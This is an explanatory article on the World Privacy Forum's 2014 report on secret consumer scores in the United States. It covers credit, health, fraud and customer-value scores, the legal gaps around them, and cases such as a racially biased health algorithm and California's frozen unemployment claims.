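# "The Scoring of America": the World Privacy Forum's 2014 report on secret consumer scores

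## What the report is and what it means by a consumer score

*The Scoring of America* is a 90-page report by Pam Dixon and Robert Gellman on the predictive scores that companies and governments in the United States give to people. The World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group in San Diego that Dixon founded and runs, published it on 2 April 2014. Gellman is a privacy consultant in Washington. Its central claim is that most adult Americans have many such scores and cannot see them. A score may rank a person by likely medical costs, by the chance that a purchase is fraudulent or by expected profit to a shop, and the person usually cannot find out that it exists or correct it. Credit scores are an exception because federal law lets people see theirs. Dixon and Gellman say the other scores are "where credit scores were in the 1950s."

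*The Scoring of America* does not call for abolishing scoring, which it describes as "not inherently evil" and sometimes useful even to the people scored. Its concern is with scores that nobody outside the company can check. Dixon had already raised consumer scoring with the Senate Commerce Committee in December 2013, in testimony titled *What Information Do Data Brokers Have on Consumers?* A week after the report came out, she said in the Los Angeles Times' *Data compilers’ secret scores have consumers pegged* (2014) that the predictions can become a person's "destiny", whether or not they are right.

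### How Dixon and Gellman found the scores

Between 2007 and 2014 the two authors searched the literature, read company websites, conducted interviews and collected the sales sheets of data brokers, which gather personal information from many sources and sell it. They had found fewer than 25 consumer scores in 2007, and by 2014 they put the number in the "hundreds".

The report's roster names only some of these scores, so a reader cannot repeat the count. Some of the apparent growth may also come from seven years of searching rather than from new scores. A real increase is still plausible, because the data used to build scores (purchase records, survey answers, online traces) grew enormously over those years.

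A sales brochure shows what the seller wants a product to predict, but very little about how well it works, who buys it or what the buyers do with it. If the product is secret, though, a brochure may be the only evidence an outsider can get.

### What counts as a consumer score

Dixon and Gellman use "consumer score" to mean the output of a statistical model that describes a person or a group and predicts their behaviour. The output can be a number, a range, a label or a yes or no, and its subject can be an individual, a household or a neighbourhood. The term therefore covers Personicx, a product of the data broker Acxiom that sorts households into named clusters by stage of life and spending.

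A test of skill is not a consumer score, because it measures what someone can do and doesn't predict anything about them as a customer. A clinical score that doctors use only to care for the patient doesn't count either, though it would seem to become a consumer score if somebody used it for another purpose. "The Scoring of America" calls its definition a work in progress, and the boundary is unclear in some cases. For example, a marketing label like "young urban renter" describes a household at least as much as it predicts anything.

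It is safer to credit Dixon and Gellman with defining the term "consumer scores" and bringing it into wider use than with coining it, since footnote 32 of their report records rare earlier uses. In a news item from later in 2014, *Scoring of America report in NYT, White House report*, the World Privacy Forum claimed to have coined the term, which is a little too strong.

Dixon and Gellman group scores partly by what they predict (health, fraud, identity, profitability, financial risk) and partly by how serious their consequences are. Some scores determine who gets a coupon or a piece of junk mail, others affect access to jobs, loans or medical care, and many fall somewhere in between.

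In an op-ed also titled *The Scoring of America*, published two weeks before the report, Dixon (2014) sorted consumer scores by how much they troubled her. She found scores that identify no individual mostly unobjectionable. The scores that troubled her most included those built on health, race, religion or sexual orientation, those aimed at people who are ill, old, very young or out of work, and any unregulated risk score that affects eligibility. She also included "aggregate credit scores", which looks like a contradiction, because an aggregate score describes a neighbourhood and identifies nobody. Presumably she is concerned about companies treating each resident according to the neighbourhood's average.

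### How a model turns facts into a score

Every score starts with factors, the individual pieces of information about a person that go into the model, such as age, income, a late payment or a magazine subscription. The model's builder also needs past cases with known outcomes. A lender, for instance, might take 10,000 old loans and mark which borrowers repaid.

For credit, the usual technique is logistic regression. The analyst looks for one weight per factor, so that the weighted sum of a borrower's factors comes as close as possible to the logarithm of the odds of repayment:

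ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here p is the probability that the borrower repays, the x's are the factors and the b's are the weights. For a new applicant, the lender enters that person's factors, calculates the sum and converts it to a convenient scale. Suppose the lender sets 600 points to mean odds of 15 to 1, and every additional 20 points doubles the odds. Then 620 means 30 to 1, and 640 means 60 to 1.

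Fraud detection more often relies on neural networks. These pass the factors through several layers of weighted sums, with a non-linear step after each, so the effect of one factor can depend on the others. For example, a large purchase might have no effect on the score at a shopper's usual address but a large effect at a new one. However, nobody can read the reasons for a score off a short list of weights. Lenders therefore have some reason to keep using regression, because US law requires them to tell rejected applicants why they were turned down.

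One score can also be a factor in another. Freddie Mac, one of the two big companies that buy home loans from American lenders, disclosed in June 2000 that credit bureau scores were among the three most important factors in its automated system for judging mortgages. This example comes from the *Prepared Statement of The Federal Trade Commission on Credit Scoring* (2000), testimony to Congress by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Fannie Mae's rival system produced a recommendation to "Accept," "Refer," or "Refer with Caution" instead of a number, but that is also a score by Dixon and Gellman's definition. When one score is used to produce another, an error in the first file carries over into every later result, and a person who gets the file corrected may not know that the later results exist.

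Adding more factors to a model does not always improve it. With enough factors, an analyst will find patterns that hold in the old cases by chance and fail on new ones, which statisticians call overfitting. If 1,000 factors had nothing to do with repayment, about 50 of them would still pass the usual 5 percent significance test by chance. A careful builder guards against this by holding back some cases and testing the finished model on them, but outsiders cannot tell whether a given builder did so.

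Dixon and Gellman compare what is public about the best-known credit score with what is public about newer consumer scores. Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, publishes five weights: 35 percent for payment history, 30 percent for the amounts a person owes, 15 percent for the length of the credit history, 10 percent for new credit and 10 percent for the mix of credit types. Some consumer scores use 1,000 factors or more, and neither the factors nor their weights are public.

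The contrast is real, but the FICO figures are weights for whole categories, and no one can calculate a score from them. The FTC noted that closing a few accounts could help one consumer and hurt another, because the factors interact. Greg Fisher, who ran a campaigning website on the subject, spent 1997 and 1998 asking the credit bureaus how many credit cards a person should have to get the highest score. His *Credit score disclosure timeline, 1996-2005* records an Equifax employee's reply that there was "no one magical number", which was probably true, and that the details were proprietary. Equifax staff also told him in October 1997 that there was no highest score, and in December that it was about 850.

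### Three laws with a gap between them

Three federal laws bear on scores of this kind, and each takes hold at a different place.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 governs reports that consumer reporting agencies, such as the three national credit bureaus, supply for decisions on credit, insurance, jobs or housing. It lets people see their files and dispute mistakes, and a company that turns someone down because of a report must tell them so. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 governs the lending decision. It bars lenders from using race, sex, marital status, religion and similar traits, and requires them to give reasons for a refusal. Whether HIPAA, the US health privacy rules, applies depends on who holds the information. It covers care providers, insurers and their contractors, and hardly anyone else.

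A consumer score can use the kinds of facts that the FCRA, ECOA and HIPAA protect and still fall outside all three laws. Suppose a data broker buys a household's shopping records, combines them with a survey in which someone ticked "diabetes" and the average credit standing of the neighbourhood, and sells the resulting score to a retailer, who uses it to choose which customers get the good offers. The FCRA probably does not apply, because the retailer is not deciding on credit, insurance, a job or housing. ECOA does not apply because nobody is lending. HIPAA does not protect the survey answer, because the broker is neither a clinic nor an insurer.

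Whether the FCRA and ECOA apply to a score depends heavily on its use, so the answer could change if a lender used the same score to refuse a loan. That is little comfort to the person scored, who does not know how the score is used. Dixon and Gellman add that when the factors are secret, it may be impossible to tell whether a score breaks an anti-discrimination law that does apply.

Because the statutes leave this gap, "The Scoring of America" judges scoring by an older and broader standard, the Fair Information Practices. These are eight privacy principles, best known from guidelines that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development issued in 1980. They call for limits on collection, good-quality data, a stated purpose, use only for that purpose, security, openness about what records exist, a right for individuals to see and challenge their data, and someone accountable for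 compliance. Secret scores do worst on openness and on the right of individuals to see and challenge their data.

### How the credit score became public

Dixon and Gellman base their whole argument on one precedent, the credit score. It was also secret until lawmakers gave consumers access to it after years of complaints.

The statistical idea goes back to 1941, when the economist David Durand compared good and bad instalment loans to find which borrower traits distinguished them. Fair Isaac began selling scoring systems to lenders in the 1950s, but each system served a single lender. Credit bureaus did not supply scores until the late 1980s, according to the FTC's *Commentary on the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (1995), so the three-digit number that Americans now call their credit score was unavailable to them for little more than a decade.

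The legal dispute was over whether a score counts as information in a person's file, which the FCRA entitles people to see. In May 1990 the FTC said it does not. In February 1992 the agency reversed itself after learning that some lenders received only the score, not the report behind it. The credit industry objected, and the FTC asked for comments and received them from eighty parties. In September 1995 it returned to its first position. It reasoned that the law defines a file as what a bureau has "recorded and retained", and that a bureau calculates a score when a client asks, sends it off and does not keep it. On that logic, a company can withhold any score from its subject by recalculating it each time and storing nothing.

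Dixon and Gellman wrongly date the reversal to 2002. The correct dates would have served them better, because they show that a regulator ordered disclosure and then withdrew the order, so officials had chosen secrecy rather than failed to notice it.

The industry's one good argument in that debate was that borrowers could already see the data in their files and already got reasons when a lender refused them, so the score itself added little. This was at least half right for credit scores in 1995, but it does not apply to consumer scores, whose subjects mostly have neither the data nor the reasons. The report's comparison with the 1950s holds up rather well here, since a borrower before 1970 had no federal right to either.

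In 1996 Congress settled the matter for a while by adding an exemption for credit scores to the FCRA, as the newsletter editor Evan Hendricks recounted in his testimony *What Borrowers Need to Know About Credit Scoring Models and Credit Scores* (2008). The online lender E-Loan disrupted this arrangement in February 2000, when it began showing people their FICO scores for free on its website. More than 25,000 people logged in during the first two months, according to company figures reported in American Banker's *E-Loan Offers Free Credit Scores as Sub for Fair, Isaac*, though Dixon and Gellman give the same figure for one month. E-Loan stopped showing the scores on 7 April, after Equifax cut off its service and Trans Union threatened to do the same.

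Fair Isaac had enforced clauses in its contracts with the bureaus that barred lenders from giving out scores merely on request. Its spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (2000) that scores could change by the hour and that lenders weighed them differently, so focusing on one number would be misleading. In September 2000, the FTC acknowledged that a score alone could confuse people, but concluded that they should receive it with an explanation.

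California acted first. Its senate passed SB 1607 by 32 votes to 1 in May 2000, and the governor signed it, according to Fisher's chronology, on 29 September. Fair Isaac and Equifax started selling scores to the public the following March, a few months before the new duty on mortgage lenders took effect. The Los Angeles Times' *For a Fee, Consumers Will Be Able to View Credit Scores Online* noted that Fair Isaac had at first fought disclosure, arguing that consumers would not understand their scores.

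Sources disagree about whether California's law gave people the score their lender used. Hendricks told Congress that it did so for mortgage applicants, while a speaker in American Banker's *Sites Selling Fico Scores Get 40 Million Hits* said that the law didn't require this. For scores that people request from a bureau, the second reading is closer to the text, because the California Civil Code's *Consumer Credit Reporting Agencies Act* (2000) provides for a notice warning that the lender's model may be different.

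The federal law followed on 4 December 2003, when the president signed the Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act. It let everyone buy a credit score from the bureaus and required certain mortgage lenders to give applicants one free (FTC, 2010). The bureaus did not have to sell the score that lenders saw. According to the FTC's notice on the *Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act*, they could sell a "mortgage score" or an "educational score" instead, and the requirement did not cover scores for car loans, credit cards or insurance.

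Hendricks called the educational credit scores "FAKOs". One used its own scale, which ran up to 950, so a buyer could easily mistake a middling score for a good one. Even a genuine FICO score could differ from the one a lender received. People had to give their exact Social Security number to see their own reports, but a lender's request could succeed with only seven of the nine digits correct, so the lender's report might include somebody else's debts.

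Until 2011, a lender that used a credit score in setting markedly worse terms did not have to include that score in its notice to the borrower. The Federal Reserve Board and FTC (2011) added this requirement when they amended their rules on risk-based pricing, the practice of charging riskier borrowers more.

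## Health scores

FICO, formerly Fair Isaac, introduced its Medication Adherence Score in June 2011. The score runs from 1 to 500 and predicts whether a person will take prescribed medicine as directed. Dixon and Gellman report that a patient who scores above 400 is likely to take the medicine, while one who scores 200 or below may get a reminder.

FICO can calculate the score without any medical records. It needs only a name and address to look a person up in commercial databases, and it bases the score on the data there. In its launch announcement, FICO (2011) presented this as an advantage, because a client could get scores for any group of patients without supplying "prescription claims or sensitive health information".

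The case for such a score is reasonable. The announcement cited industry estimates that up to half of the 3.2 billion prescriptions in the US each year are not taken as directed, and that this is the main cause of 10 percent of hospital admissions. A company selling a remedy has a motive to pick high estimates, but the problem is real and reminders are inexpensive. A wrong score usually results in an unnecessary phone call.

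However, the announcement doesn't say how often the score is right. A low score also doesn't explain why a person might skip doses. A FICO representative told Kiplinger's for *Did You Take Your Medicine Today?* that late bill payers score lower, perhaps because they are less organised. Lack of money seems at least as likely an explanation, and a reminder wouldn't help someone who can't afford the pills.

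Clients receive the score but not the data behind it, so a pharmacist cannot check it. Patients cannot buy their own scores, and the representative doubted that patients would find them useful. Deven McGraw, a health privacy specialist at the Center for Democracy & Technology, disagreed. She told Kiplinger that the data could be false, and that a pharmacist might treat a reliable patient differently because of traits shared with unreliable ones.

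The campaign group Consumer Watchdog feared that insurers would use low scores to refuse treatment, but insurers said they only wanted to send reminders. FICO named marketing by drug companies as another use. Its announcement quoted an analyst who estimated that the industry lost more than $35 billion a year in revenue because patients missed their medicine.

### When HIPAA covers a score

HIPAA applies to a score only if the score is health information about an identifiable person and a care provider, insurer or contractor bound by HIPAA holds it. A prediction about whether someone will take their medicine is plausibly health information of this kind, so whether HIPAA applies usually depends on who holds the score.

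Suppose an insurer sends FICO a list of members with diabetes and asks for their scores. HIPAA protects the list even if it contains only names and addresses, because it shows who has diabetes. FICO works as the insurer's contractor here and must handle both the list and the scores under HIPAA. The insurer can use the scores to send reminders, but it generally needs the members' permission before selling the scores to a drug company.

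Now suppose the drug company gets its names from a data broker, which collected them through a survey that asked about diabetes, and orders scores for the same people from the same model. HIPAA does not protect these scores, even if they are identical to the earlier ones, because it does not cover the broker or the drug company, and FICO is not working for anyone it does cover. If the drug company later gives a score to a clinic, and the clinic puts it in a patient's chart, HIPAA protects the clinic's copy but not the drug company's.

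This difference also affects whether people can see their scores. Consumer Watchdog complained that FICO told patients to ask their insurer or doctor. That advice can work, because HIPAA gives patients a right to see most records that an insurer or doctor uses to make decisions about them. But it doesn't help someone whose score is held only by a drug company's marketing department.

FICO advertised the score as "HIPAA-compliant", but patients can learn little from that label because a seller that uses no medical records can comply easily and may not be subject to the law at all. HIPAA does cover some of the clinical scores on Dixon and Gellman's list when care providers use them, as the health policy blog Health Populi noted in 2014. One is the SF-36, a questionnaire about physical and mental health.

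### Predicting illness from household purchases

Besides the Medication Adherence Score, which predicts a habit, Dixon and Gellman describe an attempt to predict health itself from consumer data. Garla and colleagues presented this work in 2013 at SAS Global Forum, a conference for users of SAS's statistical software. Using an insurer's data, they tested which of about 1,500 facts about households predicted an individual's health risk. The predictive facts included clothing purchases, television use and ethnicity.

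Some of these links are easy to understand, since clothing sizes reflect weight and hours of television may reflect how little someone exercises. Other links could result from overfitting, which is a serious risk when analysts test 1,500 factors.

How much consumer data adds depends on what the insurer already knows. An insurer with years of someone's medical bills has little need to infer diabetes from their shopping. For a new customer, it may have only an age and an address, so purchase data could help a lot. Milliman (2023), an actuarial consultancy, found a similar pattern in life insurance: consumer data predicted deaths strongly on its own and improved predictions further when added to other data. Medical costs may not follow the same pattern as deaths, though. Milliman also warned that some fields describe a household or a whole ZIP code, so a factor that appears personal may be an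 average of the neighbours.

Insurers had a particular reason to want such predictions around 2013, because the Affordable Care Act (ACA), the 2010 health insurance law, was about to stop them from rejecting applicants or charging them more because of illness. The Actuary's *Predictive Modeling with Consumer Data* (2011) suggested that insurers could still use consumer data to find and market to profitable members. An insurer can still leave a sick person's household off its mailing list, and the household will probably never know.

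### The Affordable Care Act risk score

The ACA has its own health score, which is partly meant to remove this temptation. The score estimates how much an enrollee's care will cost relative to the average. Dixon and Gellman call it "a proxy score for how sick a person is".

The government uses the score to transfer money between insurers, a process called risk adjustment. Each enrollee gets a score based mainly on age, sex and diagnoses. The government averages the scores for each plan and compares the result with the average for the state's market. It then transfers money from plans with healthier members to plans with sicker members.

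For example, take two plans of equal size in a state where the average premium is $500 a month. One has an average risk of 0.9 and the other 1.1, against a market average of 1. Leaving aside the formula's corrections for age, local costs and the generosity of each plan, the transfer per member is

(plan risk ÷ market risk − 1) × average premium

The plan with healthier members therefore pays $50 per member per month, and the plan with sicker members receives $50. An insurer that attracts only healthy people loses much of the gain from doing so. According to Becker's Payer Issues' *Insurers owe $11.2B in 2025 ACA risk-adjustment charges*, 557 plans took part for 2025, and Blue Shield of California received about $1.4 billion in its home state.

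Dixon and Gellman wrongly wrote that the ACA score would be phased out by 2018. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the risk adjustment system, calls it "the permanent program" in a fact sheet, CMS (2025), and has since set rules for another year in its *HHS Notice of Benefit and Payment Parameters for 2027 Final Rule* (2026). The mistake most likely arose because the ACA also created two temporary programs to steady the new insurance markets, reinsurance and risk corridors, both of which ended after 2016.

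The ACA score also fits poorly among secret scores. CMS publishes the factors and their weights, and it runs a programme to validate the data that insurers submit, which matters because insurers gain by recording more diagnoses. Enrollees don't normally see their own scores, and a leaked score could hurt someone. But when used as intended, the score gives insurers less reason to avoid sick people.

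### A score that predicted the wrong thing

Predicted cost is a natural proxy for sickness. The difference between the two hardly matters for risk adjustment, which compensates insurers for cost, but it matters a great deal when a hospital uses predicted cost to decide who gets extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Science, October 2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial score used this way.

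The score was used to select patients for a programme that offered dedicated nurses and extra appointments. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th for the programme. The researchers had the scores, the inputs and the later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. Outsiders studying a commercial model almost never get all three.

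Their test was whether the same score meant the same thing for both groups. If R is the score and Y an outcome, an unbiased score satisfies

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

The test requires Black and White patients with equal scores to have the same average outcome. The score nearly passed when the outcome was the next year's costs. In the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But it failed badly when the outcome was health. Black patients at the 97th percentile of scores had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

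Both results can be true because Black patients had lower medical costs than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, by an average of $1,801 a year. A model that predicts spending accurately will therefore rank Black patients below equally sick White patients. All of the patients had insurance, so a lack of it does not explain the difference in costs. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, time off work, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

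Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the gap would raise the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This widely quoted figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because it comes from a simulation that swaps healthier White patients for sicker Black ones using their actual health, which a real model would have to predict. To test real models, the researchers trained three new ones on the hospital's data that differed only in the outcome they predicted. The table shows who and what ended up at or above the 97th percentile.

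| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients but made the scores somewhat worse at predicting cost. Doctors, who made the final decisions for most patients, corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those enrolled, compared with 18.3 percent if enrolment had followed the scores alone.

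The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients nationwide and found the same problem. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with cost. This cut the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients, compared with White patients at the same score, by 84 percent, from 48,772 to 7,758.

This case is a problem for a remedy that relies on publishing factors. The model's inputs were age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and past costs, and it excluded race. A patient or regulator reading that list would probably have found nothing wrong. Knowing that the model predicted cost would have been a better clue, but measuring the harm still required linking scores to medical records.

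The study indirectly supports Dixon and Gellman's worry. The score was built on insurance claims rather than shopping data, and a hospital bound by HIPAA was using it, so privacy law did not protect against this kind of error. A consumer-data model trained on past medical spending would presumably have the same flaw. Including ethnicity could make the flaw worse, since the model could then learn directly that some groups cost less.

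### Consumer data in care programmes

The best argument for using consumer data in health care is that it can reveal needs that medical records miss. Predilytics, an analytics company, found that an insurer's members were more likely to be hospitalized if they lacked transport or couldn't get a prompt appointment, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's 2014 article *Minutely detailed data betrays personal health trends*. That gives an insurer a reason to look at car ownership and a fairly obvious way to help. Around the same time, the largest hospital chain in the Carolinas was using algorithms to find high-risk patients in consumer data on 2 million people, according to a Bloomberg article quoted by Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system.

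Other inferences are much shakier. NPR reported that insurers' models treat a woman's recent name change as a sign of possible pregnancy, because she may have just married, or of stress, because she may have just divorced. They also link buying plus-size clothing to depression. Even if these patterns hold on average, they will be wrong about many people, and the brokers' data also contains errors.

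Companies have continued to use consumer data to predict people's health. Personify Health (2024), which runs health programmes for employers and insurers, advertised 275 million consumer data points and more than 1,000 predictive models, with inputs that included purchasing habits and car or home ownership. Its models estimate a person's risk, how receptive the person will be to help, and how much difference help would make. Estimating who will benefit is better than assuming that the most expensive patients will. But selecting the most receptive people could make the choice of patients worse if those who are hardest to reach need the most help. In 2026 SAS was still selling software that combines health and non-health data, and it named Evernorth Health Services, part of the insurer Cigna, as a company that adds "other external data" to claims.

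Public evidence on how well these products work is thin, and most of it comes from the sellers. A 2024 anti-discrimination rule from the federal health department added one check. From May 2025, it required providers and insurers that take federal money to look for patient care tools that use race, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to make reasonable efforts to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. Such a search would have found the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, because it used age and sex, but would not have identified its choice of cost as the target. The rule probably doesn't cover a drug company that scores households for marketing.

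## Fraud scores and consumer value scores

Fraud scores usually take effect much faster than health scores. When someone pays by card, the bank's software takes a fraction of a second to estimate the chance of fraud, and a bad score can stop the payment at the till. The case for secrecy is also strongest for fraud scores, because thieves who knew how they worked could more easily evade them.

### How Falcon and the ID Score work

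FICO's Falcon scores card transactions. It keeps a profile of each card's normal use, including typical amounts, places and times, and compares every new purchase with that profile. A neural network turns the comparison into a score of up to 999, where a higher number means more risk. If the score is above a cut-off chosen by the bank, the bank may decline the purchase or ask the customer to confirm it.

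ID Analytics scored applications instead. Its ID Score, which also ran up to 999, estimated the chance that someone applying for a credit card or phone contract was using another person's identity. Clients sent the company the applications they received, and its software looked for links between them. If one Social Security number appeared with four different names in a week, for example, the score went up.

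This method can wrongly flag victims of identity theft. Suppose a thief uses a woman's Social Security number to apply for six credit cards from an address in another state. When she applies for a phone contract a month later, her application looks like the seventh in a suspicious series, and her address doesn't match the others. Dixon said in 2014 that people who had just married could have similar trouble, and that a bad identity score makes it hard to open a bank account or buy a phone. Some of these mistakes are unavoidable because a new name or address can be a sign of fraud, but someone who has never heard of identity scores has little chance of getting a mistake corrected.

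### Why most fraud flags can be wrong

Dixon and Gellman cite an accuracy of about 85 percent for fraud scoring, with a false positive rate of about 4 percent. Both figures sound good. Read the first as the share of frauds that the score catches and the second as the share of honest transactions that it wrongly flags, and consider 10,000 transactions, of which 100 are fraudulent:

- Frauds flagged: 0.85 × 100 = 85
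- Honest transactions flagged: 0.04 × 9,900 = 396
- Share of flags that are wrong: 396 ÷ (85 + 396) ≈ 82 percent

Most flags are wrong because honest transactions far outnumber frauds. If only 10 of 10,000 transactions were fraudulent, about 98 percent of the flags would be wrong, even though the score would be no worse at telling the two apart.

The calculation takes the 4 percent to be the share of honest purchases that are flagged. If it were instead the share of flags that are wrong, only three or four honest purchases would be flagged along with the 85 frauds. A bank that stopped one honest purchase in 25 would soon lose customers, so card issuers presumably set a stricter cut-off and let more fraud through.

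Even five false alarms per fraud may be reasonable when each one only means the customer gets a text message, but much less so when a flag blocks a bank account or a benefit payment.

### Would disclosure help fraudsters?

The industry responds to calls for openness by saying that fraudsters would use the information to avoid detection. Dixon and Gellman answer that people made the same objection to disclosing credit scores.

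Fraud scores are less comparable to credit scores than *The Scoring of America* suggests. A borrower who learns that late payments lower a credit score, and starts paying on time, becomes a better risk, whereas a thief who learns that purchases under $50 rarely get flagged will keep each purchase below that amount. So there is a good case for keeping the exact factors and cut-offs of a fraud score secret, but a much weaker one for hiding from honest customers that a score caused a refusal, or for keeping them from correcting the data behind it.

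Sift, a company that scores users for websites such as Airbnb and OkCupid, tried partial disclosure. In April 2019 the Wall Street Journal's Christopher Mims reported that Sift tracked 16,000 factors but could not produce a file on a named person on request. By that summer it was providing such files. Kashmir Hill of the New York Times wrote, in an article that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted, that she asked for hers and received more than 400 pages. They included every message she had sent to Airbnb hosts, years of Yelp delivery orders and a log of each time she had opened her phone's app for Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. CRM Buyer's *Data Brokers’ Secret Scores Can Cripple Consumers* reports that many entries also recorded her device and its IP address.

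A file like this lets people check whether the records are theirs, which is what a victim of identity theft most needs. It doesn't show how a model combines 16,000 factors, so a thief would learn little from it about beating the score. The greater danger is that a thief could request somebody else's file. Hill reported in 2020 that Sift had received more than 16,000 requests after her article and had hired a firm to check people's identity documents and selfies.

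### California's frozen unemployment claims

California offers a much larger example of what happens when a fraud flag is wrong. During the pandemic, criminals took more than $800 million from the state's unemployment programme through claims in prisoners' names alone, according to Government Technology. The Employment Development Department (EDD), which runs the programme, told the California State Auditor that it hired Thomson Reuters in December 2020 to review its claims. The Thomson Reuters tool combined a database of public and proprietary records, such as addresses and Social Security numbers, with software from its subsidiary Pondera that looked for irregularities.

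KPBS (2022) reported that the state ran nearly 10 million claims through the software and then cut off benefits on 1.1 million of them. The state gave the workers no warning. According to a passage quoted in CalMatters' *How California mistreated its working families* (2022), workers had to prove their identity through a private service, ID.me, to get their money back, or the state would close their accounts permanently.

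More than 600,000 of the flagged claims were legitimate, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2022), which advises California's legislature, so at least 55 percent of the flags were wrong. The false positive rate was at least 6 percent, since 600,000 is 6 percent of the 10 million claims and fewer than 10 million were honest.

The true error was probably higher, because the count includes only people who managed to verify their identity. The other 500,000 or so claims were not all fraudulent. According to Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it’s still getting a handle on unemployment fraud*, about 409,000 people had verified as of February 2021, another 454,000 had never opened the email telling them to, and 71,000 had given up or failed. EDD then listed only 67,000 of the claims as known or suspected fraud. Many of the unopened emails probably went to criminals who had moved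 on, but some must have gone to honest people who missed them.

EDD deserves some of the blame along with the software. The Legislative Analyst attributes the flags to both EDD and its contractor, and EDD chose to stop the payments first and check afterwards. That choice cost legitimate claimants weeks of income. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022) describes how they also had trouble getting help because frustrated callers had overwhelmed EDD's phone lines.

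The federal pandemic benefits that attracted most of the fraud have since ended. An analyst at the office told KPBS that "risk exposure for the state no longer exists". If so, an even larger share of the flags from the same software with the same cut-off would now be wrong, because there would be less fraud to find.

### Scoring what a customer is worth

Fraud scores and value scores overlap in practice. For example, shops use secret scores to decide whether to accept a returned purchase, and a customer who returns a lot may be dishonest or simply expensive to serve.

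The simplest value score is customer lifetime value, an estimate of the profit a company can expect from someone over their whole relationship. HuffPost, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that this score could affect whether a customer waits on the phone for a few seconds or 45 minutes, and that a better score could improve the odds of an airline upgrade. Companies have long favored their best customers, and a long wait on the phone is a small harm.

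Dixon and Gellman worry more about value scores that come close to measuring credit. The Los Angeles Times listed one that was said to predict a person's job security, and through it their future income and ability to pay. Experian, one of the three national credit bureaus, sold two others. Its ConsumerView Profitability Score ranked households from 1 to 13 by how likely they were to be profitable and to pay their debts. Its Median Equivalency Score ran from 360 to 840, much like a credit score, but described everyone in a nine-digit postal code (ZIP+4) area, often one side of a street or a single apartment building.

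An individual's score can be far from the average, even in such a small area. Suppose nine people on a street have credit scores of 580, 590, 600, 600, 610, 620, 640, 700 and 800. The median is 610, so a company that relies on it will treat the person with 800 as a mediocre risk.

### How a household score escapes the FCRA

Dixon and Gellman think that such scores avoid the FCRA because of whom they describe. The reasoning goes like this:

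1. The FCRA's protections apply to a "consumer report", which is roughly information about a consumer that a seller supplies for an eligibility decision, such as one on credit or insurance.
2. The law defines a consumer as an individual.
3. A household score describes everyone at an address, and a ZIP+4 score everyone on a stretch of street, so neither is about an individual.
4. Neither score is therefore a consumer report, so the FCRA gives nobody any rights over it.
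5. The buyer can still treat each person according to the score for their address.

Sellers have a strong reason to keep their products from counting as consumer reports. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an FTC order that stopped Trans Union from selling marketing lists drawn from individuals' credit files, because those lists were consumer reports.

The FTC's January 2016 report, *Big Data: A Tool for Inclusion or Exclusion?*, undercuts part of the argument. In 2011, FTC staff had written that information is not a consumer report if it doesn't identify a specific consumer, even if a lender uses it to decide whom to accept. The 2016 report rejected that statement. If a firm prepares a report for an eligibility decision about particular applicants, the FTC will treat it as a consumer report even if the names have been removed. Suppose a lender sends an analytics firm an applicant's ZIP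 code and shopping habits, without the name, and asks how creditworthy such people are. The firm's answer probably falls under the FCRA.

So aggregation alone does not exempt a score from the law, and the gap is narrower than Dixon and Gellman thought, but it still exists. Experian calculated its scores in advance and sold them for marketing, with no particular applicant in mind. The hardest case is a lender that buys a table of such scores for marketing and later looks up an applicant's street in it. The seller did not prepare the table for a decision about that applicant, so the FTC's test may not cover it, although the lender would still have to obey ECOA. The 2016 passage is also only the FTC's reading of the law, and a court could disagree.

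### Marketing tool or credit score?

The industry defends value scores as marketing tools that help a company decide where to send its letters, and says a household with a low score gets less junk mail. Critics reply that the scores could serve as "unregulated proxies for credit risk," as American Banker's *Consumer Profitability Scores* put it.

The critics are right about at least one kind of use. A bank might mail its best credit card offer only to households with high profitability scores. If nobody in the other households applies for that card, the bank never refuses them and never has to give reasons. The effect on them is close to that of a refusal, except that they don't know about it. This is less serious than a real refusal because anyone who hears of the card elsewhere can still apply.

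How often this happens is much less clear. Sellers have a motive to call a score a marketing tool when the law treats marketing more leniently, and outsiders rarely see how buyers use the scores.

### How accurate the data is

Early evidence pointed to inaccurate data, but it was weak. In 2014 the National Consumer Law Center, a legal advocacy group, asked 15 volunteers to get their files from data brokers and check them. The volunteers found mistakes ranging from wrong email addresses to serious errors about the person. A sample of 15 is enough to show that some files contain errors, but far too small to estimate how many do.

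In a bigger test, *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling?*, Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019) examined more than 90 audiences, or groups of web users who supposedly share a trait, from 19 data brokers. Compared with picking users at random, buying an audience raised the share who had a given trait by between 0 and 77 percent on average. If a quarter of all users have the trait, a 77 percent increase brings the share to only 44 percent, so most of the audience would still lack it. But the brokers built these profiles mainly from web browsing, and files based on names and postal addresses may well be better.

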